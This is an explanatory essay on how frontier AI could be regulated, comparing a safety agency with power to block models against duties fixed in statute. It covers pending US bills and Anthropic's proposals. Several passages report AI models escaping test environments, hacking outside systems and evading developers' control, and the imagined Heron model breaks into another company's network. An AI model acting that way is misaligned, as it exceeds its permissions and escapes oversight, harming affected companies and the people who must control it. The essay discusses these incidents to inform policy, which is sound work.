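# A safety agency for frontier AI, or rules fixed in law

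## Statutes, agencies and the oversight of frontier AI at the end of 2026

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models. They write software, carry out research and operate computers with little supervision, and the same abilities can be used in cyberattacks. The debate over regulating them is about what developers should have to do, who should decide that, and how easily the decision can be changed later. One camp wants a safety agency like the regulators for aircraft and nuclear reactors, with staff who test models, stop dangerous ones and revise the technical requirements as the technology changes. Another wants the legislature to write the requirements into law, so that companies know what they must do and officials have less discretion.

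### The layers of regulation

Regulation usually consists of four kinds of text, one resting on another. In the United States the procedures for changing them are these:

| Layer | Who can change it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the president | Both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, or two-thirds of each chamber override a veto |
| Agency rule | The agency, within the powers that a statute gives it | The agency publishes a draft, takes comments from the public, answers the significant ones and publishes a final text with its reasons |
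| Technical standard | A committee of experts, often at a private standards body | Members, many of them from industry, revise the text by consensus |
| Guidance | The agency alone | The agency publishes a new text, usually without a comment period |

The differences matter most when a number turns out to be wrong. If Congress wrote the number into a statute, correcting it takes another act of Congress. If the statute told an agency to choose the number, the agency can correct it by publishing a draft and taking comments, as the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires for most federal rules. The agency also has to justify the change, because a court can strike down a rule that goes beyond the statute or lacks a reasoned basis.

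A technical standard is binding only when a statute, rule or contract requires compliance with it. American regulations that adopt a standard normally adopt a particular edition, so that edition stays in force until the agency amends its rule, even if a better one has been published. Guidance is the quickest to change but the weakest, because companies are free to ignore it, though few will if the agency that wrote it can also fine them.

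The European Union and Britain have similar layers under other names. In the EU, the Parliament and the Council pass the main law, and the European Commission can amend some details through "delegated acts", which the Parliament or the Council can veto. British ministers fill in the details of acts of Parliament through statutory instruments.

A president's executive order directs federal agencies. It can impose duties on private companies only where a statute or the Constitution already gives the president that power, and any later president can revoke it with a signature. Voluntary commitments by companies are not law.

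A single bill can combine statute, agency rules and yearly review. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (a Republican) and Lori Trahan (a Democrat) released in mid-2026, would set in statute which models it covers. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would also let the Secretary of Commerce make rules, for instance on when a change to a model counts as "substantial" and so triggers new duties. From 2028, the head of the government's testing centre would recommend each year whether to update key definitions.

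### Fixed rules and broad duties

Whoever writes a requirement also has to choose how much of its content to settle in advance. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a fixed rule: the driver can read the number on the sign and check it against the dial. A duty to drive with care is a broad duty. Nobody knows exactly what it demands on a given night until a court looks back at what the driver did. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, made this timing the definition, with the law getting its content either before people act or afterwards. (Legal theorists like Kaplow call a broad duty a "standard", which has nothing to do with technical standards.)

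A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is needlessly slow on an empty road at dawn and much too fast when the same road is icy, yet a driver who does 30 on the ice has obeyed it. The duty of care covers the ice, but careful drivers may disagree about what it requires, and they find out who was right only after a crash.

Kaplow compares the costs of fixed rules and broad duties. With a fixed rule, the lawmaker works out once what safe driving consists of, whereas under a broad duty drivers, lawyers and judges have to work it out again in each case. If writing the rule costs *R* more than writing the duty, and each application of the rule saves *s*, then the rule is cheaper overall when *n* × *s* exceeds *R*, where *n* is the number of applications. Speed limits easily meet this condition because millions of drivers are on the road every day.

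Frontier AI is a harder case. Only a handful of companies build such models, so *n* is small, and the lawmaker incurs much of *R* again each time a technical advance makes the rule obsolete. Both facts favour broad duties, but they don't settle the matter, because the calculation leaves out the harm caused by wrong decisions. A company that misjudges what "reasonable care" requires might do harm that no later judgment can repair.

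The choice between a fixed rule and a broad duty is separate from the choice between a legislature and an agency. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a statute, places a very broad duty on American employers to keep their workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The agency that enforces the act has a specific rule that the top rail of a guardrail must stand 42 inches high, plus or minus 3 inches.

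The draft Great American AI Act combines fixed rules with a standard that is open to interpretation. A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody was at imminent risk of death or serious injury. It would also have to hire licensed outside auditors to judge whether its precautions against catastrophic risk were "adequate", a word that could mean something different in 2030 without any amendment.

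A statute that sets broad duties may last for decades, but it gives companies little of the certainty that people usually want from legislation. An agency that writes detailed numerical rules provides more certainty but can still fall behind the technology.

### The powers of a safety agency

An agency can do only what a statute empowers it to do, and "a safety agency for AI" could mean quite different bodies depending on which of these powers it held:

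- Setting technical standards: specifying how developers must test, build or secure a system, or adopting a specification that an expert committee wrote.
- Testing: running its own trials of a product, before or after the product goes on sale.
- Licensing: approving an activity that the law otherwise forbids. For AI the activity might be training a model, using it inside the company or releasing it to the public.
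- Inspection: entering premises, reading records and questioning staff without waiting for something to go wrong.
- Recall: ordering a product already in use off the market or back for repair. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off. Nobody can call back a model whose files the public has already downloaded.
- Investigation: establishing the cause of an accident, with power to demand documents and testimony.
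- Penalties: imposing fines, or asking a court to impose them.

Agencies differ in the powers they hold. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes. It can also order recalls, but it does not license new models, because manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects reactors and fines their operators. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but can only recommend changes, as it cannot write safety rules for airlines or fine them. An important difference between proposals to regulate AI "like cars" and "like reactors" is therefore whether a developer has to wait for permission.

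### Which models the law covers

Any of these arrangements needs a test for which models count as frontier models. What a model can do is hard to know before it exists, so most laws start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training the model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. A common approximation multiplies three numbers: six, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens, that gives

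6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26 FLOP.

The best-known compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, is 10^26 operations. The state laws of California, New York and Illinois use it, and so does the Great American AI Act draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25, a tenth as much. The federal draft would cover only developers that also have more than $50 million in revenue, whereas the state laws apply a revenue test only to "large frontier developers", a narrower group.

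A compute threshold has practical advantages. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, an auditor can check it against records of chip use, and a university or small start-up is unlikely to reach 10^26 operations by accident. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and it may become a worse one as training methods improve.

### Two problems of timing

People argued about when to regulate new technologies long before frontier AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic statement of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early in a technology's life, society can still control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are plain, but people and businesses depend on the technology. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes his conclusion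 that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

This is the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite it far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, much of which is about ways out of it. He wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open, to prefer choices they could easily correct, and to stop any one technology from becoming too entrenched to change. On this view, whether an early rule is right matters less than how hard it would be to undo if it proved mistaken.

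California's law is an attempt to answer Collingridge's dilemma for AI. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report by thirteen writers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench policies that don't work and waiting may leave society exposed. The law has developers disclose how they manage risks and public bodies check their claims, so that later laws can draw on more evidence. The report notes that in the year after the law passed, AI models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without authorisation. This evidence weakens the case for waiting on the ground that the risks are hypothetical, but it doesn't show which rule would have prevented the break-ins.

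Even if lawmakers knew everything they needed to know, law would still change more slowly than technology, a gap legal scholars call the pacing problem. Legislatures deadlock, agencies find their own rules laborious to revise, and courts take years to decide a case. As a result, some hazards fall under outdated rules and others under none.

The pacing problem only partly supports the case for an agency. Supporters often treat it as their best argument, since an agency can amend a rule without waiting for a legislature to agree, but the problem applies to agencies and courts as well as legislatures. The Collingridge dilemma also applies to both statutes and agencies. It is a reason to keep detailed requirements out of a statute that is hard to amend, but a new agency with thousands of staff, licence-holders and established procedures could also become hard to change.

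### Who oversees frontier AI in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute on the safety of frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. Federal oversight relies on executive orders and voluntary commitments. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show the government their models before release, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that it gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch. The administration finalised the testing framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

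In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a four-point accord with the White House on internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reads it as a decision to stay with self-regulation. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies agreed the hiring date with the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The task force's name follows an executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

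The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, is the federal office that tests frontier models. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the older abbreviation is still in use. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. ABC News found in November that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its reports, and that its officials have been reporting informally to the White House. Critics fear that politics will bias its findings, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) gave a similar account in October, describing a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. Both stories rest on unnamed sources.

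The European Union comes closest to having a regulator with binding powers over frontier models in general. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, but developers do not need a licence before a release. The United Kingdom relies on its AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models by agreement with the companies and cannot stop a launch. In China, rules issued in 2023 by the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. In practice this works much like a licence, but it is aimed largely at political content and applies to public services more than to the models themselves.

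American legislators now have stronger options. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Other people would rather have the legislature set duties and limits in statute and leave officials as little discretion as possible. Others would leave the checking to private evaluators, an industry body or voluntary testing, and some hold that national regulators cannot do the job without an international agency. Much of the disagreement is about how fast fixed rules go out of date, what regulation achieved in aviation and nuclear power, whether tests of AI models are good enough to certify anything, and whether an agency would move faster than a legislature.

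## The case for a safety agency with power to block models

The government must approve the design of a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it, but an American company can sell a new AI model, even the most capable in the world, without any official's permission. Supporters of a safety agency want a public body to examine such a model before it goes on sale, with the power to block it, or to order it off the market later if it turns out to be more dangerous than the tests suggested.

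### Licensing proposals in 2023

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed such an agency to a Senate subcommittee. It would license any AI project above a certain scale of capability and revoke the licences of developers that broke its safety standards. He also wanted independent experts to audit the models. The tests he proposed included whether a model could copy itself onto other computers and escape from its developer.

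Two months later, Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors from AI companies, universities and think tanks set out the reasoning for the idea in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in a frontier model, sometimes only after release. They also argued that safeguards against misuse are unreliable once the public can try to bypass them, and that abilities spread because thieves can copy a model's files, developers can publish them and rivals can reproduce the work. These problems favour acting before release, because afterwards a developer may not know what its model can do and may be unable to recall it. Anderljung and his colleagues wanted experts to write safety standards, developers to register and report on their models, and a supervisory authority to enforce the standards, possibly through licences.

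In September 2023 the senators who had led the hearing with Altman, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, published a short framework for a law. It proposed an independent oversight body that would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and could audit those developers.

Congress passed none of this. After taking over in 2025, the Trump administration turned away from its predecessor's focus on AI risks and began clearing obstacles to American companies in their race with China, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Altman also changed his position, telling senators in May 2025 that making companies wait for government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead.

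### Amodei's argument

The case revived in 2026, and the person who made it most fully was the head of a rival company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. His argument for regulation has roughly these steps:

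1. A law written before anyone understands a danger will probably aim at the wrong things, so at first developers should only have to disclose what they are doing.
2. Frontier models have since become dangerous in ways that are definite enough to legislate about.
3. Governments already demand tests of other technologies that are both indispensable and able to kill many people, and can keep unsafe products off the market.
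4. Governments should have the same power over frontier models, confined to a few named risks and protected against political abuse.

Amodei was cautious about early laws partly because of his experience at Anthropic, which has its own voluntary rules on when a more capable model needs stronger safeguards. With a rigid list of requirements, he writes, the ones that hardly matter are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. The 95% is an impression he doesn't support with data, but the complaint is believable from someone who has had to follow such a list. A legislature cannot rewrite a statute in a week, as a company can with a voluntary policy. For this reason he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risks that the governor vetoed in 2024.

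So the company supported disclosure laws instead, including those that California, New York and Illinois later passed. Anthropic's own 2025 proposal would have required developers to describe how they planned to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, name a responsible officer, protect whistleblowers and keep old safety plans for five years. Developers would largely have decided what their plans contained. Amodei expected the disclosures to produce evidence that would help legislators later write narrower and better laws.

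Amodei thinks that evidence has now arrived, most importantly in Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic announced in April 2026. It was far better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws, and he argues that this put banks, infrastructure and national security at risk. Others drew similar conclusions. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, noticed the biggest change among senior Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI.

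Mythos Preview is strong evidence about cyberattacks but much weaker evidence about the other dangers on Amodei's list. In June he could say only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious trouble from models acting on their own might not be far behind. Events over the summer support the second forecast, as models broke out of companies' test environments and hacked other companies' systems. The danger from biological weapons is still mostly a prediction, but nobody wants to wait for an attack to confirm it.

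Amodei compares AI to aircraft, cars and drugs because the modern economy depends on them and because bad design or careless operation can kill many people. The comparison also limits what he is asking for, since aviation regulators exist so that people can fly, and they expect to approve most of what a competent manufacturer brings them. He writes that the most powerful systems may soon look more like nuclear material that somebody could put in a weapon, and that governments may then need harsher measures than the ones he proposes. Severe biological risks might be a reason, because in biology the attacker has a strong advantage over the defender.

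This is in some tension with Amodei's complaint, in the same essay, that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European regulator. He fears that a flood of drugs discovered with AI will overwhelm the system. He explains that he wants caution with AI and speed with drugs because AI brings new dangers quickly, while AI-designed medicines may be safer and more predictable than the regulator assumes. That is a fair reason to treat them differently, but it doesn't show that an AI regulator would avoid the problems he criticizes in drug regulation.

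### What Anthropic proposed in June

Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified outside evaluator would test whether each model above a compute threshold could carry out serious cyberattacks, help someone make a biological weapon, escape its developer's control, or automate AI research enough to bring those other dangers closer. If the results persuaded the government that the risks were unacceptable, it could block or reverse the model's release.

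Anthropic published a legislative framework with the essay, and Quartz reported the details. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if the developer earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Developers would test their own models, publish summaries, have at least one independent evaluator review the findings, and protect their model files from theft. Penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and increase with repeated violations. State laws would stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as strict.

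Amodei leaves open whether the evaluators should be officials, as at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, but he insists on the power to block models. An agency with its own testing staff is one way to exercise that power, and many of his allies think it is the best way, but other arrangements would also fit his argument.

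An administration could also use the same power to punish a company it dislikes. The government already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Quartz.

Amodei's main protection is to confine the blocking power to the four named risks, so an official who disliked a chatbot's politics would have no ground for stopping it. The agency would also have to consider an outside assessment, and he wants further measures against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though he doesn't spell them out. Elsewhere in the essay he suggests that anyone facing adverse government action should have access to AI as capable as the government's own, which a company fighting a blocking order would presumably have already.

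An agency limited to four named risks could do nothing about a fifth until Congress amended the statute. Amodei found this kind of fixed list very troublesome in Anthropic's own policy, but he accepts less flexibility here in return for tighter control over officials. Other supporters of an agency would weigh flexibility and control differently.

### Three bills

Three bills before Congress would enact parts of this proposal. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act a day later.

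| Bill | Who tests | What triggers review | Who sets the technical standards | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | The Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | Release, if training took more than 10^26 operations | Nobody at first; the department recommends standards to Congress | No official, on the test results alone; a developer that refuses to take part may not release |
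| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators stationed inside the companies | Use inside the company, or release | The government | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Release | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The regulator, by withholding approval |

The Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to take part in a testing programme before releasing a model, but nothing in the bill requires the model to pass. Developers would also have to hand over whatever the department asked for, including the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers adjusted during training). A developer that released a model without doing both would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. These requirements are milder than those described in Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), which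 reported a bar on selling a system until it met the bill's safety criteria.

The bill's testing programme would mainly produce knowledge. The Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment to set it up, with classified tests and teams of experts trying to defeat a model's safeguards. Within 360 days the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which it would update at least once a year. The plan could recommend licensing or a new agency. The programme would also have to work out options, including nationalisation, for dealing with a possible superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praises the bill for directly addressing the possibility of superintelligence. That is unsurprising, since MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,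 has warned about superintelligence for two decades. But a year of testing followed by a recommendation is a slow start for anyone who thinks the danger is already here.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three. Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of the current federal bills and point to a provision that would let CAISI make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or how much goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a specified amount of human oversight. Together, these powers would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other duties would start 18 months later.

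MONITOR is a licensing law in the full sense, since no developer could release an advanced model without approval. The voluntary scheme of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model, as Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, reported, and MONITOR would turn that kind of request into a condition of doing business. Private organisations would do the testing. Three months before he introduced the bill, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard. (The FRONTIER Act, the other serious bill of the season, also relies on private verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards.)

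Some proposals are stricter. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of September 2026 would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the campaign group ControlAI proposes separate licences for training a model with more than 10^25 operations, running a data centre above 10^17 operations per second, and building applications on a licensed model. A developer would need permission before training began, whereas reviews under all three bills in the table start after the model exists.

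The bills are weakest on political abuse. Under SAFE, the power to block a model would belong to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can fire at will. CAISI's officials already report informally to the White House. The sponsors promise due process, and a company could challenge an order in court, but supporters of an agency have suggested firmer protections. ControlAI would give the power to a commission outside the department, whose members would serve staggered terms, with neither party holding more than a bare majority. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes making the government go through the courts to halt a model's development or use. A judge is a good check on favouritism, but officials might not have time for a hearing if the model was already attacking hospitals.

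### One model under the SAFE AI Act

Suppose that an imaginary company, Larch, trains a model called Heron in 2030, when every part of the SAFE AI Act is in force.

Larch has already published a safety framework, as the act requires. CAISI has also made the company set limits on its development work. Larch has promised that Heron will use no more than five times the training compute of its last model, and that a human engineer will approve every change an AI system proposes to the training code. These limits are invented, but they are the kind the act would let CAISI enforce. Government evaluators work in Larch's offices throughout. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the Pentagon does something similar, stationing staff in arms manufacturers' factories to watch the work as it happens.

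Larch's engineers want Heron to start writing their software as soon as training ends, but they have to wait because the act covers use inside the company as well as release. The Risk Evaluation Act is much narrower, since it defines deployment as giving people outside the company access. Many of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that companies were still testing, and a law that applied only once a model was sold would not have covered them.

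The evaluators find that Heron can break into well-defended corporate networks, so it fails a government safety standard. Larch restricts what the model can reach, adds monitoring and submits it again. Heron passes, and the engineers can use it as their assistant. Four months later Larch wants to sell Heron to the public, and the evaluators test it again because outsiders will try things that employees wouldn't. The Commerce Secretary could stop the release if the model seemed unacceptably dangerous, but she lets it go ahead.

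In the model's sixth week on sale, customers discover a way around its safeguards against biological misuse. Larch has to report the incident. The Secretary recalls the model by emergency order, and Larch shuts off access on its own servers within the hour. If Larch had published the model's files, the government's last chance to block the model would have been the tests before release.

Larch then owes civil penalties if it broke the act's requirements, for instance by hiding an earlier incident. It is also liable for the damage if Heron broke into another company's system while doing a routine job for a customer, even though Larch never intended the break-in.

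Each decision in the story depends on somebody having written a standard first. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticized a federal blueprint from OpenAI because the most important duties it lists rely on evaluation methods that do not exist yet. The same criticism applies to SAFE. One way to begin is to define hazard levels for AI. The nuclear-style plan in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would give several federal agencies six months to do this. The levels would resemble those the Energy Department sets for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and each would require its own safeguards. Heron might have moved up a level when it learned to break into networks, and Larch would have known in advance which safeguards it then had to add.

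### Why the government should write the standards

In a letter to the Senate's leaders on 16 September 2026, published by ARI (2026), twenty organisations called for mandatory standards set by "the government, not AI companies". The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies. They rejected letting developers write the standards for the government to enforce, an approach that might seem sensible because developers know far more about their models than any official does.

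The signatories base their case on the companies' record. They accuse the leading developers of releasing products that endanger users and of not being fully open about incidents in which the companies lost control of unreleased models. They write that neither the public nor Congress can tell whether the companies keep their own safety commitments. A developer that writes its own standard can also relax it when a competitor gets ahead. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs made the same point, that "no industry gets to police itself," in the statement her office released when she published the SAFE outline.

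This is a good argument against self-regulation, and the summer's incidents make it stronger, but it is a much less complete argument for an agency. Government also sets a standard when it writes one into a statute, so the letter would fit a law that left officials almost no discretion. The case for an agency also depends on the claim that the standards will have to change often and that people who test models all the time are best placed to change them. Jacobs makes part of that claim when she describes SAFE as built to adapt as the technology changes.

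The case for having public employees do the testing, at least at first, is also practical. According to ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, private firms that could check frontier models against a standard do not yet form a working market. ARI would have the government do the checking now and gradually hand it over to approved private assurers if enough good ones appear, while keeping its authority to act. On this view, an agency is partly a way to get started, and it might test fewer models itself in 2035 than in 2028.

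### Do the large developers gain from a barrier to entry?

Anthropic would be among the first companies subject to the rules it proposes, and its critics think it would benefit greatly from them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of frightening people to bring about regulatory capture. Economists have long taken such suspicions seriously. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it to their own advantage, above all by keeping competitors out.

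Suppose that outside evaluation, security and legal work cost $50 million a year whatever the size of the company. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $500 million would spend 10%. Delay also hurts smaller companies more. An established company can sell last year's model while it waits for approval, but a start-up with one product and eight months of cash may run out of money first.

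Supporters reply that small companies would be exempt. Under Anthropic's June framework, a start-up could train a model using far more than 10^25 operations and have no obligations until it earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on research and development. A company of that size can afford an evaluator. The exemption answers most of the objection for new companies, provided it stays in the final law. ControlAI's training licence, as the group describes it, has a compute threshold but no revenue test, so it would not exempt a small company that trained a model above the threshold.

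The exemption creates a problem, because a model can be dangerous whoever trained it. If training methods keep improving, a company well below the revenue line may be able to build a model that Amodei would want tested. Raising the line protects competition but leaves more models outside the law, and nobody has found a threshold that avoids this trade-off.

The organisations behind the September letter also support binding rules. They sell no AI models, and they want the companies kept out of setting the standards. A rule may be good even if the firm that proposed it profits from it. Large carmakers can afford crash tests more easily than small ones can, but few people think cars should therefore go untested.

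The best evidence about Anthropic's motives came out in October 2026, when Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Automated AI research, the fourth risk in Amodei's essay, was not a ground for blocking. Developers could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results.

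A spokesperson said the draft represented the June proposals, but the bar for blocking a model had risen since Amodei wrote of "unacceptable risks". Safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the company had put its business interests first, and that the bill might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The draft would have required the government to prove to a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and would have overridden some state laws. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic then promised to rewrite part of the bill.

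The leak embarrassed Anthropic, but it doesn't fit the barrier-to-entry theory very well. A company that wanted regulation to crush its smaller rivals would ask for heavy duties that only a rich firm could meet. In its draft, Anthropic proposed light duties for everybody, itself included, in place of stronger ones. That was still self-interested, and it suggests that legislators have more reason to worry when a large developer helps write a weak law than when it supports a strong one.

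The objection remains strongest for open models. Companies that publish their models' files offer the main cheap alternative to buying access from Anthropic or OpenAI. Because nobody can recall those files, a careful regulator would have to be stricter with these models before release. Some of their developers are large enough to fall under any of these laws. Even if a regulator were right about the danger every time it blocked one of their models, Anthropic and OpenAI would still end up with fewer competitors.

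## The case for settling duties and limits in statute

When the imaginary company Larch wanted to sell its model Heron, the Commerce Secretary had to decide whether Heron was unacceptably dangerous. Larch could not look up the answer beforehand because it depended on her judgment, and her successor might have judged the same model differently. Supporters of fixed rules object to this discretion even when the official is honest and competent. They want the legislature to specify in law what developers must do and when the government may stop them, leaving officials the narrower job of applying the text.

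### Knowing the law beforehand

*The Morality of Law* (1964), by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, gives the best-known account of what people need from law. Fuller tells the story of King Rex, who sets out to reform his country's legal system and fails in eight ways. Rex begins by deciding each dispute without any rules. Then he writes a code but keeps it secret. He later makes laws that punish conduct from before they were passed, that nobody can understand, that contradict each other, that nobody could obey, or that change every few days. Finally, he publishes a decent code but ignores it in his own rulings.

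Fuller turned these failures into eight requirements. Laws must be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and fairly stable, and officials must follow the published rules. He thought a system that failed completely on any one of these should not be called a legal system.

The argument is especially strong for frontier AI because developers spend their money long before an official sees the result. Suppose a company spends $2 billion training a model and then learns that the government won't let it sell the model. With a published test, the company could have built the necessary safeguards along the way or trained something smaller. Without one, it has to guess what the government will accept, and it will probably hire lobbyists as well as safety engineers. Certainty can therefore make models safer as well as reassure investors, provided the published test measures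 the right thing.

Fuller did not expect any legal system to satisfy all eight requirements perfectly, since they can conflict. A rule that stays the same for ten years is easy to plan around, but by the end it may be pointless or impossible to obey.

### Elected legislators and the important choices

An AI regulator would have to decide how much risk of a biological attack to accept to get faster medical research, and perhaps whether companies may publish their models' weights. Skill in testing models doesn't qualify anyone to answer such questions for everyone else. Voters can remove a senator who answers them badly, but they don't choose who runs an evaluation team in the Commerce Department.

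American constitutional law also supports settling duties and limits in statute, though less firmly than supporters of statutes would like. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, but the Supreme Court lets Congress delegate rule-making to an agency if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is easy to meet, and the Court has not struck down a federal statute for failing it since the 1930s. Two recent decisions matter more in practice. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides questions of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. An AI agency with a vague mandate might therefore spend three years writing its most important rule and then have a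 court strike it down.

In *Power Without Responsibility* (1993), David Schoenbrod, an American law professor, criticized legislators for leaving unpopular decisions to agencies. When Congress orders an agency to clean up the air, its members take credit for the cleaner air while the agency gets blamed for the cost. Congress could do the same with AI by voting for "safety" and leaving officials to decide which company must withdraw a product.

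Congress also makes an important choice, in public and by vote, when it creates a regulator. And legislators who cannot tell a good test from a bad one may copy their technical requirements from a lobbyist's draft, which would not make those requirements more democratic. So the democratic argument is a strong reason for Congress to decide how much danger to accept, but a weak reason for it to decide how to measure that danger.

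### Discretion and favouritism

An official who can approve or refuse a model at will can also ask for something in return. A developer with a finished model loses revenue every day it waits for approval, so it will hesitate to sue the government, criticise the president or turn down a military contract, even if nobody threatens it. The official can also use this discretion to favour a friendly company whose model needs closer scrutiny.

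Precise legal grounds make such bargains harder, because the company can point to the wording and a judge can compare the decision with it. But officials still have some discretion. An AI office with a small staff would choose which developer to inspect first, just as police officers choose which speeding drivers to stop.

### What the statutes now require

The laws already in force or about to take effect are closer to this ideal than the licensing bills, because they do not require an official to approve models. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to report serious incidents and to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

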